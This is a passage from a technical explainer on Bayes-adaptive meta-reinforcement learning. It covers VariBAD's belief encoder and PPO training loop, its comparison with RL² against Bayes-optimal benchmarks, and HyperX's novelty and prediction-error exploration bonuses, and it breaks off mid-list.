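This training does not require computing the posterior $p(w \mid \tau_{:t})$. Each training episode draws a task and then generates a trajectory in it, so the true label is an exact sample from the posterior given the trajectory. Up to a constant, the loss equals $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, b_\theta)$, the reverse of the direction in variational inference, and a flexible enough network minimizes it by matching the true posterior. In the example of A and B, half of the episodes that begin without informative evidence have the label A, so the best prediction is 0.5 however many steps remain.

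The network can also learn from trajectories that earlier versions of the policy produced. The probability of a trajectory includes the policy's probability of each action, but the policy does not receive the task as an input, so these factors are the same for every $w$ and cancel from Bayes' rule. VariBAD's optimum, by contrast, depends on the policy, because its second factor is an average over future trajectories, which depend on the policy's actions.

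The designer still has to choose a form for the belief. For a point searching a semicircle, Humplik and colleagues divide the arc into ten intervals and give each a probability, so the network can rule out the parts already searched. For robots on the same arc, they use a Gaussian, which cannot represent a gap in the middle. If the label has several parts, the network treats them as independent, and the authors expect this to overstate the uncertainty. The reversed KL direction contributes to the overstatement because it heavily penalises a belief for leaving out a task that is still possible.

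On four continuous-control problems with sparse or noisy rewards, agents with a belief network trained on task descriptions outperformed all agents without such supervision. Humplik and colleagues also tried weaker labels in a harder environment called Numpad, where a rolling robot has to discover a sequence of up to four neighbouring tiles on a 3 by 3 grid. They trained on 90% of the 704 possible sequences. The full description worked best as a label. The training task's index, an expert's actions for that task and a pre-trained task vector also helped, though the last two led to more overfitting. Once the agent knew the first two tiles, its decoded beliefs about the third concentrated on tiles adjacent to the second.

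This agent's policy receives the activations of the network's second-to-last layer rather than the predicted distribution. These activations hold more information than the output, and samples from the learned posterior performed worse in early experiments. The label loss therefore helps the policy mainly by shaping a representation, as the decoder does in VariBAD. VariBAD's practical advantage is that it needs no labels, so it can also be used when a designer can collect experience from many tasks but cannot describe how they differ.

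## How the policy is trained to act on the belief

VariBAD's policy is a feed-forward network with no memory of its own. At each step it receives the environment state concatenated with the mean and variance of the encoder's Gaussian over $m$, and outputs a probability distribution over actions. In the gridworld, the belief adds ten numbers to the agent's position. Earlier events in the task can affect the next action only through these numbers.

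Zintgraf and colleagues write the policy, with parameters $\psi$, as $\pi_\psi(a_t \mid s_t, q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t}))$. The policy takes a learned version of the hyper-state as input. The formula leaves out the number of steps remaining, but the best action can also depend on it, as it did in the corridor with a safe reward on the starting cell. In such cases, a designer can add a step counter to the state.

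### Why the policy needs the whole distribution

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent much like VariBAD on several problems, including the "oracle bandit", where the agent can give up immediate reward for information. Of the first ten slot machines, one pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh, the oracle, pays a tenth of the winning machine's number, so a payout of 0.3 means that machine 3 is the winner.

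Suppose the agent has 20 pulls and each of the ten machines is equally likely to be the winner. An agent that knows the winner earns 100. An agent that pulls the oracle first earns 95.55 on average, 0.55 from that pull and 95 from the other 19. An agent that tries the machines one by one makes an average of 4.5 losing pulls before it finds the winner, and earns 82. Posterior sampling with a new draw before every pull also tries the machines one by one, so it earns the same. It never pulls the oracle, because it acts as if the machine it sampled were the winner, and an agent that knows the winner does better by pulling that machine.

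Some agents give their policy a single sample of $m$ and train it on return. Beck and colleagues describe one example, PEARL, a 2019 agent that explores by posterior sampling. Suppose each value of $m$ stands for one winning machine. A sample that points to machine 3 looks the same whether the belief in machine 3 is 0.1 or 1, so the policy has to respond in the same way, although it should choose the oracle in the first case and machine 3 in the second. The variance distinguishes the two cases because it is large in the first and close to zero in the second.

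This argument is weaker if the encoder learns to reserve part of the latent space for cases where the task is still uncertain, because a single sample from that part is then enough to indicate uncertainty. But the policy would then depend on how the encoder happens to arrange the latent space, whereas the mean and variance give it the spread of the belief directly.

VariBAD's training algorithm also learns a value function, which estimates the expected return from each hyper-state. Useful information raises this return, so VariBAD does not reward information separately. After the oracle pull, the 19 remaining pulls are worth 95, but they would be worth only 90.55 if the winner were still unknown. A first pull that gave a reward of 1 and revealed nothing would therefore lead to a total of 91.55, four less than the total from starting with the oracle. A policy that takes the belief as input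 can learn to prefer the oracle from this difference alone.

### The training loop

Meta-training repeats the following steps:

1. Sample a task for each of several parallel copies of the environment. Set the belief to the standard Gaussian and clear the encoder's memory.
2. Run the current policy for $H^+$ steps. At every step, choose an action from the state and the belief, pass the new state and reward to the encoder, and store the step along with the belief. If an episode ends early in this period, return the agent to the start but keep the task and the encoder's memory.
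3. Add the trajectories to a large buffer.
4. Update the policy and the value function on the new trajectories only, with the stored beliefs as fixed inputs.
5. Draw trajectories at random from the buffer and update the encoder and decoder on their ELBO terms.

The policy update uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. PPO makes an action more likely if it led to a higher return than the value function predicted, and less likely if it led to a lower one. Let $A_t$ be this difference, called the advantage, and let $\rho_t$ be the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximises

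$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\big].$$

The clipping removes any gain from moving $\rho_t$ further than $\epsilon$ from 1 in the direction that the advantage favours. This discourages large policy changes based on one batch of data. In the gridworld, $\epsilon$ is 0.05.

In the gridworld experiments, 16 copies of the environment each run for 60 steps, so a batch holds 960 steps from 16 tasks. PPO makes two passes over the batch, split into four minibatches, for eight policy updates. Training then updates the encoder and decoder three times, each time on 25 trajectories from a buffer that holds up to 100,000. The discount factor is 0.95 per step, so at the start of a task, a reward 45 steps away counts for about a tenth of an immediate one. The trained policy therefore favours early rewards more than one that maximises the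 undiscounted sum of rewards over all four episodes.

The two updates use different data because PPO's estimates are reliable only for a policy close to the one that collected the data. The encoder and decoder can learn from older trajectories, whose rewards and transitions are still correct examples of their tasks. The age of the data still matters somewhat, because the best encoder under the ELBO depends on the policy. Off-policy algorithms, which reuse old data for the policy too, can replace PPO. With PPO, according to the notes for Zintgraf and colleagues' code, performance depends heavily on the batch size, the number of passes over each batch and the number of parts it is split into. The notes also list the weight of the KL term as important.

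### Keeping the reward gradient out of the encoder

The VariBAD papers combine all the training in one objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi, \theta, \psi) = \mathbb{E}_{p(M)}\Big[\, J(\psi, \phi) + \lambda \sum_{t=0}^{H^+} \mathrm{ELBO}_t(\phi, \theta) \Big].$$

Here $J$ is the expected return in the BAMDP, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the ELBO terms relative to it. The encoder's parameters $\phi$ affect both $J$ and the ELBO terms, because the policy acts on the encoder's output. Full gradient ascent on $\mathcal{L}$ would therefore adjust the encoder both to improve prediction and to increase return.

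In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues block the second path by treating the belief as part of the observation, so the policy update sends no gradient back into the encoder. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which introduced HyperX, does the same, so it writes $J(\psi)$ without $\phi$. Since no parameter then receives gradients from both parts, $\lambda$ no longer balances them and only scales the encoder and decoder updates.

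Each update ignores its effect on the other part of the objective, so the resulting procedure is not gradient ascent on $\mathcal{L}$. The encoder gets no signal about which distinctions would raise the return. The policy's actions determine the trajectories that the decoder must predict, but the policy is not rewarded for making them predictable. This is useful, because a policy rewarded for predictability might stay where nothing surprising happens.

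Zintgraf and colleagues say they block the gradient because this removes the need to tune $\lambda$, prevents interference between the two gradients and saves time. It saves time because PPO makes many passes over the same data. In the task where a cheetah runs left or right, PPO makes 64 updates on each batch of 12,800 steps. With the gradient blocked, it can use the stored beliefs for all 64 updates. Otherwise, the recurrent encoder has to reprocess the histories for each one. In their ablation, passing the reward gradient through the encoder made training about 66% slower.

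The same ablation compares returns on two tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. On AntDir, where the robot must run forwards or backwards, the additional gradient slightly improved returns. On AntGoal, where it must find an unknown position, the gradient could significantly reduce returns if $\lambda$ was badly set. With two environments and few training runs, the result supports blocking the gradient as a safe default but does not rule out that a well-tuned combination would do better.

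Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran (2025), in *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, give more general reasons for blocking policy gradients from the encoder. They argue that these gradients would tie the task representation to the current policy's short-term performance, bias the belief toward immediate return, and bring the high variance of policy updates into the encoder. They also expect blocking the gradients to keep the latent space well calibrated and independent of the policy. That expectation is too strong, because the policy still determines the trajectories on which the encoder trains, and decoding the future can distort the belief even when no reward gradient reaches the encoder.

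Kuo and colleagues tested how adding the policy gradient to the encoder's training affects the belief itself, using problems small enough for an exact Bayesian solution. They trained networks to translate the agent's belief layer into the exact belief and back, then measured the translation error and the difference in return. They found no consistent improvement. On a two-armed bandit, all four measures improved by less than 0.01 each, but on the oracle bandit, one measure of the difference in return worsened by about 0.11. Their agent predicts only the next step, so the result may not carry over exactly to VariBAD.

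Agents that learn the belief from task labels show a similar pattern. Humplik and colleagues trained an agent with a separate belief network, which receives no gradient from the policy or value networks, and compared it with an agent that applies the label loss directly inside those networks. The agent with the separate network did better, including on the difficult Numpad task. But the agents also differ in architecture, so the blocked gradient may not explain the whole difference.

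### The price of separate training

An encoder trained only on the ELBO retains information that helps the decoder, even if it is irrelevant to the agent's decisions. Suppose two coin flips define a task. One decides whether a lamp lights up after moves to the left or after moves to the right, and the agent makes 60 such moves. The other decides which of two doors hides a large reward, and the agent opens one door once. Once both facts are known, storing the lamp rule in $m$ improves the reconstruction term by $60 \ln 2 \approx 42$, while storing the correct door improves it by only $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. The lamp rule adds more because it helps prediction more often, but the return depends only on the door.

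If $m$ is large enough, the encoder can store both facts and the policy can learn to ignore the lamp. The small loss from giving the gridworld agent 1,000 latent coordinates suggests that unused inputs do little harm. The imbalance matters more when $m$ is very small, when the KL penalty is heavy, or early in training, when the decoder has learned only the most frequent patterns. A decoder that predicts only rewards, as in the robot experiments, would not train the encoder to store information about the lamp, but it would also not train it to store a change in the transition rule unless that change helped to predict rewards.

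DREAM, an agent from *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020), selects information by whether it helps the policy earn reward. During training, an encoder converts the task's identity into a short code for a policy that maximises reward. A penalty on the information in the code removes whatever the policy does not need, which here would be the lamp rule. A separate exploration policy learns to recover only the information left in the code. Unlike VariBAD, DREAM needs task identities during training. The general objection to VariBAD's approach, stated by Beck and colleagues, is that training task inference on any objective other than return may be suboptimal for return.

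Separate training also means that the policy's inputs keep changing while the encoder learns. The ELBO does not determine which code the encoder uses. In the corridor, positive $m$ could stand for a goal on the right or on the left, and the ELBO stays the same if the encoder and decoder switch sign together. The code can therefore drift during training without lowering the ELBO, and a policy that has learned the old code then has to adjust.

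Two features of the training loop limit the damage from encoder drift. PPO trains on beliefs from the current encoder, so it never mixes beliefs from old and new encoders in one batch. The implementation also normalises the policy's latent inputs, which corrects changes of scale but not of sign. Letting the reward gradient into the encoder would not stop the drift, and according to Soufi Enavati and colleagues it would make the inputs even less stable. The VariBAD papers do not measure how much training time the drift adds.

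### What happens in a new task

At test time, the networks' weights are fixed. In the gridworld, the agent starts at the bottom left with a belief of mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. This starting belief is the same wherever the agent begins, because the encoder in the published code isn't given the first state. The policy computes an action from the position and the belief, and the agent moves. The encoder then takes the new position and the reward and outputs a new mean and variance. The policy uses this updated belief and the new position to choose the next action.

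In one typical run that Zintgraf and colleagues show, the agent finds the goal after about 25 steps. The first episode ends after 15 steps, before the agent has found the goal, and the agent returns to the start. The encoder's memory carries over, so the agent can continue its search in the second episode. Once the agent reaches the goal and its belief settles, the same policy that directed the search keeps it there and takes it back after the next reset.

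The agent adapts to a new task only through the changing output of its encoder, which is where *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, locates task inference. This adaptation uses no gradient steps, decoder or search through possible futures, although the method can be extended to plan with the decoder at test time.

Removing the decoder and the ELBO from VariBAD leaves a recurrent network that feeds a policy. This is essentially RL², which Duan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues proposed in 2016. An RL² agent receives its previous action and reward at every step, and its memory may come to hold a belief if that helps it earn reward. Without the ELBO, the reward gradient has to train the recurrent network, so it can no longer be blocked from reaching that network. A difference in performance between VariBAD and RL² may therefore come from the decoder's training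 signal, the absence of reward gradients in the encoder, or the explicit mean and variance. Kuo and colleagues narrow down the cause by giving their RL² agent the same layers as their predictive agent, except for the decoders, and by also testing the predictive agent with the reward gradient switched on.

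## How close the learned agents come to Bayes-optimal behaviour

VariBAD and RL² both train their networks to raise the average return over sampled tasks, rather than solving the BAMDP directly. Researchers call the result approximately Bayes-optimal because that average is also the BAMDP's objective.

### Why average return is the right objective

Write $h_t$ for the history up to step $t$ and $P_M$ for the probabilities of the next state and reward in task $M$. If the policy $\pi$ sees the history but not the task, and all tasks share a starting state, a whole trajectory has probability

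$$\begin{aligned}
P^\pi(\tau) &= \sum_M p(M) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, P_M(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \\
&= \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t) \sum_M b_t(M)\, P_M(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).
\end{aligned}$$

The top line describes meta-training, which draws a task and runs the policy in it. The bottom line describes the BAMDP, in which every new state and reward comes from a mixture of the candidate tasks, weighted by the current belief. The two are equal because the policy's factors are the same for every task and can be moved outside the sum, and Bayes' rule splits the remaining sum into one prediction per step. Every history-dependent policy therefore earns the same average return in both settings, so the same policy is best in both.

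*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) develops this argument for agents with memory in general, and describes Bayes' rule as implicitly filtering the training samples. In the corridor, for example, the training program places the goal on the left or right by a coin flip. The goal is always on the left in simulated episodes where the agent has found the right end empty, and about half the time in those where it has visited only the middle cells. An agent that learns which actions earn reward after each history is therefore learning from the posterior, even though nobody has computed it.

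An agent trained this way considers only its average return, which is why *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes Bayes-optimal agents as risk-neutral. In the corridor with a safe reward on the starting cell, an agent with two five-step episodes can stay put for a guaranteed total of 6, or search and end up with either 8 or 5.2. Meta-training favours searching because its average is 6.6, even if the designer strongly dislikes the worse outcome. Ortega and colleagues warn that such strategies are brittle when the model of the world is wrong, for example after training in an imperfect simulator.

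### What can keep an agent from the optimum

The identity concerns the best of all history-dependent policies, while training searches only those that the network can represent. The network's memory must distinguish any two histories that call for different behaviour. This is easy for an agent that predicts tosses of a coin with unknown bias. Twenty tosses can produce more than a million sequences, but the optimal prediction depends only on the number of heads, which has 21 possible values. Ortega and colleagues note that in tasks without such symmetries, the number of cases to learn can grow exponentially with episode length.

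Even if the network can represent the optimal policy, training may not find it. Ortega and colleagues assume in their analysis that training does find it, and call this "a very strong assumption". Part of the difficulty is that the agent produces its own training data, and the most useful trajectories come from a good policy, which it does not yet have. If its early policies seldom find any reward, training can fail even when the agent receives the exact belief as an input.

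VariBAD's separately trained encoder is another possible source of error. Even perfect policy training would find only the best policy given the encoder's beliefs, and that policy is Bayes-optimal only if those beliefs retain all the information needed to choose actions optimally.

Runs longer than those used in training pose a further risk. The recurrent network then reaches combinations of memory and input that did not occur in training, and the training objective does not determine how it handles them.

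### Return, actions and belief as separate measures

Researchers can compare a trained agent with the Bayes-optimal one by its return, by its actions after the same history, or by its internal belief. An agent can match on one of these measures and differ on another. In the corridor, going left first earns exactly as much as going right first, so two agents can earn equal returns while acting differently. The hand-written rule "walk right and turn round if the end is empty" is Bayes-optimal for eight steps but contains no probabilities, so optimal actions do not imply a correct belief. Posterior sampling has the exact belief in the same corridor but earns 3.5 instead of 5.

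How much the belief matters depends on what it is used for. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026), for instance, bases an exact safety analysis on the physical state and the true belief, but its practical method replaces that belief with a learned latent representation. The analysis still applies only if this representation agrees with the posterior in the respects the analysis uses, which high returns would not show.

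### The gridworld: four exact solutions in twenty runs

The 5 by 5 gridworld is small enough to write the optimal search strategy by hand. Zintgraf and colleagues trained VariBAD with 20 random seeds and four episodes per task, then averaged its returns over all possible goal positions. VariBAD's average return is close to that of the Bayes-optimal strategy. It matches the informed agent's return from the third episode, while the Bayes-optimal strategy does so from the second.

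Zintgraf and colleagues inspected the individual runs and found that only 4 of the 20 VariBAD agents, and none of the RL² agents, had learned the exact Bayes-optimal solution. The other agents came very close. They fell short in the second episode, where the cells they still had to search did not all lie on a shortest path from the start.

A simple calculation shows why this flaw is so common and lowers the return so little. Suppose the goal cannot be in the start cell or the three cells around it, which leaves 21 candidates. The first step can only reach an excluded cell, so the agent can check at most 14 candidates in the first episode. A shortest path to the opposite corner can pass through the remaining seven. An agent that leaves those seven for last can search them in the second episode and still reach each one as fast as an agent that knew where the goal was. Without discounting, its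 average return is 4.0 in the first episode and 11.1 in each later one, or 37.2 over all four.

The exact solution thus requires a first-episode route that checks a new candidate at every step after the first and leaves exactly the right seven cells. If an agent's route is slightly wrong and it reaches one of the last seven cells two steps late, it loses 2.2 in one task out of 21, which lowers its average total by about 0.1. A plot of average returns would hardly show the difference, and noisy returns give a training algorithm little signal for correcting the route.

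The seed counts are weaker evidence that VariBAD outperforms RL² than they may seem. If four exact solutions were distributed at random among the 40 runs, all four would be in VariBAD runs about 5% of the time.

VariBAD and RL² differed more clearly when they ran for longer than in training. Zintgraf and colleagues ran both for six episodes without resetting their memory. RL²'s return dropped after the fourth episode, which they attribute to instability in its 128-dimensional hidden state. VariBAD's return remained stable because its belief had already settled.

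### Prediction tasks and two-armed bandits

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested recurrent agents without a decoder on 14 tasks with known solutions. Ten are prediction tasks, in which the agent sees draws from an unknown distribution, such as tosses of a biased coin, and gives probabilities for the next draw. The other four are two-armed bandits. All episodes have 20 steps. For each task, they trained ten networks and evaluated them on 500 episodes.

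For prediction tasks, the researchers summed the KL divergence between the trained and Bayes-optimal agents' predictions over an episode. For bandits, they compared expected rewards instead, because a bandit can have several optimal policies. By these measures, the trained networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from the Bayes-optimal agents. The ten networks trained on each task behaved differently early in training but converged to nearly the same behaviour. They also continued to behave well when the researchers extended the episodes to 30 steps.

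For the bandits, the reference agent always plays the machine with the highest Gittins index. Gittins's proof that this is optimal assumes discounted rewards that continue forever, but these episodes stop after 20 steps, so the reference is, strictly speaking, an approximation. The result for the prediction tasks does not depend on this reference.

Mikulik and colleagues also tested what happens when the optimal policy lies outside the network class. They replaced the recurrent network with one that receives only a fixed number of recent steps as input. Short windows reduced performance sharply. A window as long as the episode restored almost all of the lost performance on some tasks, but on others performance levelled off.

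Mikulik and colleagues compared the agents' internal states by treating each agent as a machine whose state changes with each input. One machine simulates another if a fixed translation turns the other's states into its own while preserving the transitions between states and the outputs. They trained a small network to translate in each direction, then measured the error in the translated states and the difference in the outputs.

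Translating the trained network's memory into the Bayes-optimal agent's statistics worked well, with almost no difference in outputs. Translating in the other direction was less accurate, and the outputs did not always match. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks remember more than they need. The Bayes-optimal predictor stores only counts, so it is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads. A recurrent network may be in a different state after each sequence, and no translation can recover both states from the same counts. Training does not penalise this extra information because it does not affect the predictions.

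In the bandit tasks, the correct statistics could often be recovered from an untrained network's memory about as accurately as from a trained one's. A large random network tends to map each history to a different state, so a flexible enough translator can compute the belief from that state. The two to four main directions of variation in memory account for 93–98% of its variance before training and 88–97% after. So neither a decodable belief nor a compact memory proves that the agent has learned to infer the task. The comparison of outputs is also needed to check that the agent uses the information correctly.

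*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* examines the same question for transformers, which read the whole history at once. According to a proposition in this 2026 study, a transformer that meets certain assumptions chooses among Bernoulli or Gaussian bandit arms using only each arm's number of pulls and total reward. Researchers could test for this by shuffling the history and checking whether the action probabilities stay the same. However, this test would not distinguish posterior sampling from the Bayes-optimal policy, because both depend on the history only through the belief.

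### Tasks in which information has a price

Two-armed bandits involve no travel and no actions that serve only to gather information, so Kuo and colleagues used six classes of task, including the oracle bandit. In some of these tasks the hidden state changes over time, whereas a BAMDP assumes that the task stays fixed. The researchers trained at least five agents of each type and ran the same translation test on histories generated by the Bayes-optimal agent. The table shows some of their results, with translation errors in hundredths.

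| Task | Agents near the optimal return | Agent's layer → true belief: RL² | Predictive agent | True belief → agent's layer: RL² | Predictive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | Both | 5.4 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Bandit with changing odds (symmetric) | Both | 0.19 | 0.21 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Moving tiger, 80% accurate sounds | Both | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| Oracle bandit | Predictive only | 6.5 | 0.08 | 51 | 2.3 |
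| Cart with a hidden goal | Both | 2.4 | 0.24 | 31 | 13 |

Kuo and colleagues conclude that the predictive agent represents the Bayes-optimal belief more faithfully than RL². Translating in both directions between each agent's layer and the true belief suggests a narrower conclusion for some tasks. With changing odds and with the moving tiger, the true belief can be recovered from RL²'s layer at least about as accurately as from the predictive agent's. RL²'s only shortcoming there is that its layer also contains details of the history that the belief leaves out. In the oracle bandit, RL² also fails to represent the belief itself. On the ordinary bandit and the cart, RL² represents the belief less accurately but still approaches the optimal return.

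In the oracle bandit, RL² correctly learned to pull the oracle first but did not consistently use the information it revealed. Each episode has six pulls. Without discounting, an agent that pulls the oracle and then the winning machine earns 25.55 on average, while one that never pulls the oracle and tries the machines in turn earns 14.4. An agent that pulled the oracle but always ignored the result would earn only 11.55.

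RL² also fell short on the hardest version of the tiger task, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100 and opening the treasure's door gives 10, so opening a door has a positive expected reward only when the agent is more than 91% sure the treasure is behind it. Listening gives a reward of −1 and a noisy hint about the tiger's position, and the tiger changes sides with probability 0.1 at every step. If the hints are 80% accurate, two identical ones in a row make the agent sure enough to open a door. If they are 70% accurate, it needs five, and even an endless run of identical hints would raise its certainty only to about 92%. Only the predictive agent approached the optimal return in the hardest version.

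The KL term contributed to the predictive agent's success. To measure its effect on the oracle bandit, Kuo and colleagues replaced the agent's belief layer with a translation of the true belief. This changed the return by 0.03 with the KL term and by 0.59 without it. As with VariBAD's latent variable, the layer's size mattered only when it was small. One or two dimensions were too few for the oracle bandit, and larger sizes up to 32 worked similarly well.

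A better representation may also help when the task changes. Kuo and colleagues trained agents on the moving tiger with 70% accurate hints and tested them with 80% accurate ones. The predictive agent scored −15.9 and RL² scored −25.6. But an agent that listened for 30 steps and never opened a door would score about −15.7 after discounting. The predictive agent's advantage may therefore come mostly from opening the wrong door less often rather than from finding the treasure.

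### Why locomotion has no exact reference

Researchers usually compare these agents on simulated robots, for which the Bayes-optimal return is unknown. Computing it requires full planning over beliefs, which *EUBRL* (2025) describes as typically intractable. Zintgraf and colleagues therefore compare VariBAD with an agent trained with a description of the task and with separate experts trained on each task. They treat these agents' results as an approximate upper bound.

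De Vries, He and colleagues (2026), in *VariBASed*, state the inequality behind this comparison. In simplified notation, with $J_M(\pi)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ in task $M$, it is

$$\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_M\big[J_M(\pi)\big] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_M\big[\max_\pi J_M(\pi)\big].$$

The left side uses one history-dependent policy for all tasks, while the right side uses the best policy for each task. In the eight-step corridor, the two sides are 5 and 7, so an agent that earned 5 would be Bayes-optimal and still fall 2 short of the informed agent. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a racing driver who has to accelerate and brake a few times to find out how slippery the track is, which slows even a Bayes-optimal driver in the first race. A gap between the learned agent and the informed agent may therefore come from the return lost while identifying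 the task, a flaw in the learned agent, or both.

A small gap is easier to interpret, because a learned agent that almost matches a truly optimal informed agent must be almost Bayes-optimal too. VariBAD comes close to the informed agent on several locomotion tasks, where frequent rewards reveal the task within a few steps. However, the informed agents are also trained with PPO and may fall short of the true optimum, so some doubt remains about whether VariBAD is almost Bayes-optimal on these tasks.

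Kuo and colleagues designed the cart in their table as a simplified version of the cheetah that must run left or right. The cart moves along a line towards a hidden goal at −1 or +1, and each reward is a noisy measure of its distance from the goal. A single probability describes the belief, so the researchers could compute a nearly exact optimum on a fine grid of beliefs. Both types of agent came close to this optimum. But every reward is informative except at the midpoint between the goals, so the cart hardly has to explore. The result is therefore stronger evidence of near-optimal behaviour on the cheetah task than on tasks where a robot must search a large area before any reward is informative.

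## Sparse rewards and the exploration bonuses of HyperX

A large search area is already a problem during meta-training, because an untrained policy acts almost at random. Suppose the corridor from the worked example is longer, with the two possible goals 20 cells from the start. If episodes last 50 steps, an agent that steps left or right at random reaches one of the ends in about 1 in 110 episodes. With the goals 30 cells away, it does so in about 1 in 34,000.

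Researchers call such rewards sparse, and with them VariBAD's belief learning and policy learning can each prevent the other from improving. If no trajectory contains an informative reward, trajectories from different tasks look alike. The decoder can then predict them without knowing the task, and the KL term favours an encoder that leaves the belief unchanged. The policy receives the same belief in every task, so exploring does not increase its return. If movement is penalised, PPO trains the policy to move less, which makes the agent even less likely to find an informative reward.

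HyperX, short for hyper-state exploration, keeps VariBAD's encoder, decoder and policy and adds two reward bonuses during meta-training. One is for reaching novel hyper-states, and the other is for reaching places where the decoder still predicts badly.

### Exploring a task and exploring strategies

*Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two kinds of exploration. Task-exploration is what the trained agent does to learn about a new task, and every reward it gives up counts against it. Meta-exploration is trying out different ways of task-exploration during meta-training, when lost rewards do not matter as long as the agent gathers the data it needs. According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the ordinary randomness of the training algorithm often provides enough meta-exploration. The tutorial adds that the distinction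 can blur because both levels learn from the same data.

The HyperX paper introduces an environment called Treasure Mountain to show a case where ordinary random exploration is not enough. A treasure lies somewhere on a circle of radius 1, and the agent starts at the bottom of the circle with 100 steps to find it. At each step it can change each of its two coordinates by up to 0.1. Each step within 0.1 of the treasure gives a reward of 10, and the agent can stay there and keep collecting it. Elsewhere on or inside the circle, each step carries a penalty of 5. A mountain of radius 0.5 sits in the middle, where the penalty rises gradually to 5.5 at the top. The agent observes its own position and two further numbers, which give the treasure's coordinates when the agent is within 0.1 of the mountain top and are zero otherwise.

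The agent can walk round the circle until it meets the treasure, or climb the mountain, read the coordinates and go straight there. If it moves 0.1 per step, the walk takes about 30 steps on average and the route over the mountain takes about 18. Each of the 12 steps saved adds 15 to the return, because the agent gains 10 instead of losing 5. Without discounting, the climb therefore adds about 180, while the mountain's extra penalty subtracts about 2.

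An agent that has not yet learned to use the coordinates gets none of this gain. It still has to search the circle after the climb, so it wastes about 18 steps and loses about 270 in reward. Most of this loss comes from having less time at the treasure rather than from the penalty for climbing. The climb becomes worthwhile only after the agent has learned to interpret what it sees at the top, and it cannot learn that without going there. A policy trained on reward alone stops climbing before it learns this.

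### A bonus for novel hyper-states

To reward novelty, HyperX needs a measure of how often the agent has been in a similar situation. Counting visits does not work for continuous states and beliefs, so HyperX uses a method called random network distillation. It involves two neural networks that each turn a hyper-state into a vector of 128 numbers. The first network, $g$, has random weights that never change. Training adjusts the second, $f$, to reproduce the output of $g$ on the hyper-states that the agent has visited. The bonus is the remaining error:

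$$r^{\text{hyper}}(s_t^+) = \big\| f(s_t^+) - g(s_t^+) \big\|^2, \qquad s_t^+ = (s_t, b_t),$$

where $b_t$ is the mean and variance from the encoder. The error is small for familiar hyper-states, on which $f$ has had practice, and large for unfamiliar ones. The output of $g$ has no meaning of its own, and $g$ is not a policy, although *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* describes HyperX as distilling policies from random networks. The general method can average over several pairs of networks and subtract an estimate of irreducible noise. HyperX uses a single pair and sets the noise term to zero.

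In the corridor, an agent that has found the right end empty must walk back through cells 1, 0 and −1. It has visited these cells most, so a bonus based on the cell alone would be almost zero on the walk back. But the agent has seldom stood on them while knowing that the goal is on the left, so the hyper-states are still new. A bonus based on hyper-states therefore rewards the part of the search that posterior sampling leaves out.

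The same state can have a different value in each task, so exploring it in one task reveals little about its value in another. Different ways of exploring also lead to different beliefs in the same state. A bonus on the pair of state and belief therefore rewards the agent for trying different strategies as well as visiting different places.

### A bonus for poor predictions

This works only if the belief contains information about the task. Early in meta-training it does not, because the encoder is still untrained. The hyper-state bonus then amounts to little more than a bonus on states, and it can run out before the belief has become useful. HyperX therefore also rewards the agent where the decoder still makes mistakes:

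$$r^{\text{error}}(r_t, s_t) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t})}\big[\log p_\theta(r_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t, m) + \log p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, m)\big].$$

The implementation estimates the average with a single sample of $m$. If tasks differ only in their rewards or only in their transitions, VariBAD trains only the corresponding decoder, and HyperX uses only the corresponding part of the bonus.

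This bonus differs from the usual curiosity bonus, which rewards events that a model failed to predict, because the encoder has already received $r_t$ and $s_t$ when it produces the belief. The bonus is high if the encoder did not store this information or the decoder cannot yet use it. Suppose the agent steps onto the goal in a gridworld. If a half-trained decoder gives the observed reward a probability of 0.05, the bonus is $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. Once the encoder and decoder work together and the probability is 0.95, the bonus falls to about 0.05. On Treasure Mountain, the bonus is high at the top, where the two extra observations change from zero to coordinates that the untrained networks cannot reproduce.

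The reconstruction-error bonus is not enough either, because the agent receives it only in places it already visits. If the rewards within easy reach are the same in every task, the decoder soon learns to predict them, and the bonus fades before the agent has found anything informative about the task. The hyper-state bonus pushes the agent further out even when the decoder's predictions are good. Once the belief is accurate, only this bonus still encourages the agent to test what it can do with that belief.

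### The training algorithm

With both bonuses, the policy maximises

$$\hat{\mathcal{J}}^+(\psi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H^+-1} \gamma^t \big( R^+_{t+1} + \lambda_h\, r^{\text{hyper}}_{t+1} + \lambda_e\, r^{\text{error}}_{t+1} \big)\Big],$$

where $\lambda_h$ and $\lambda_e$ set the weights of the bonuses. Meta-training follows VariBAD's loop with four changes:

1. After every step, compute both bonuses for the new hyper-state and store them with the step.
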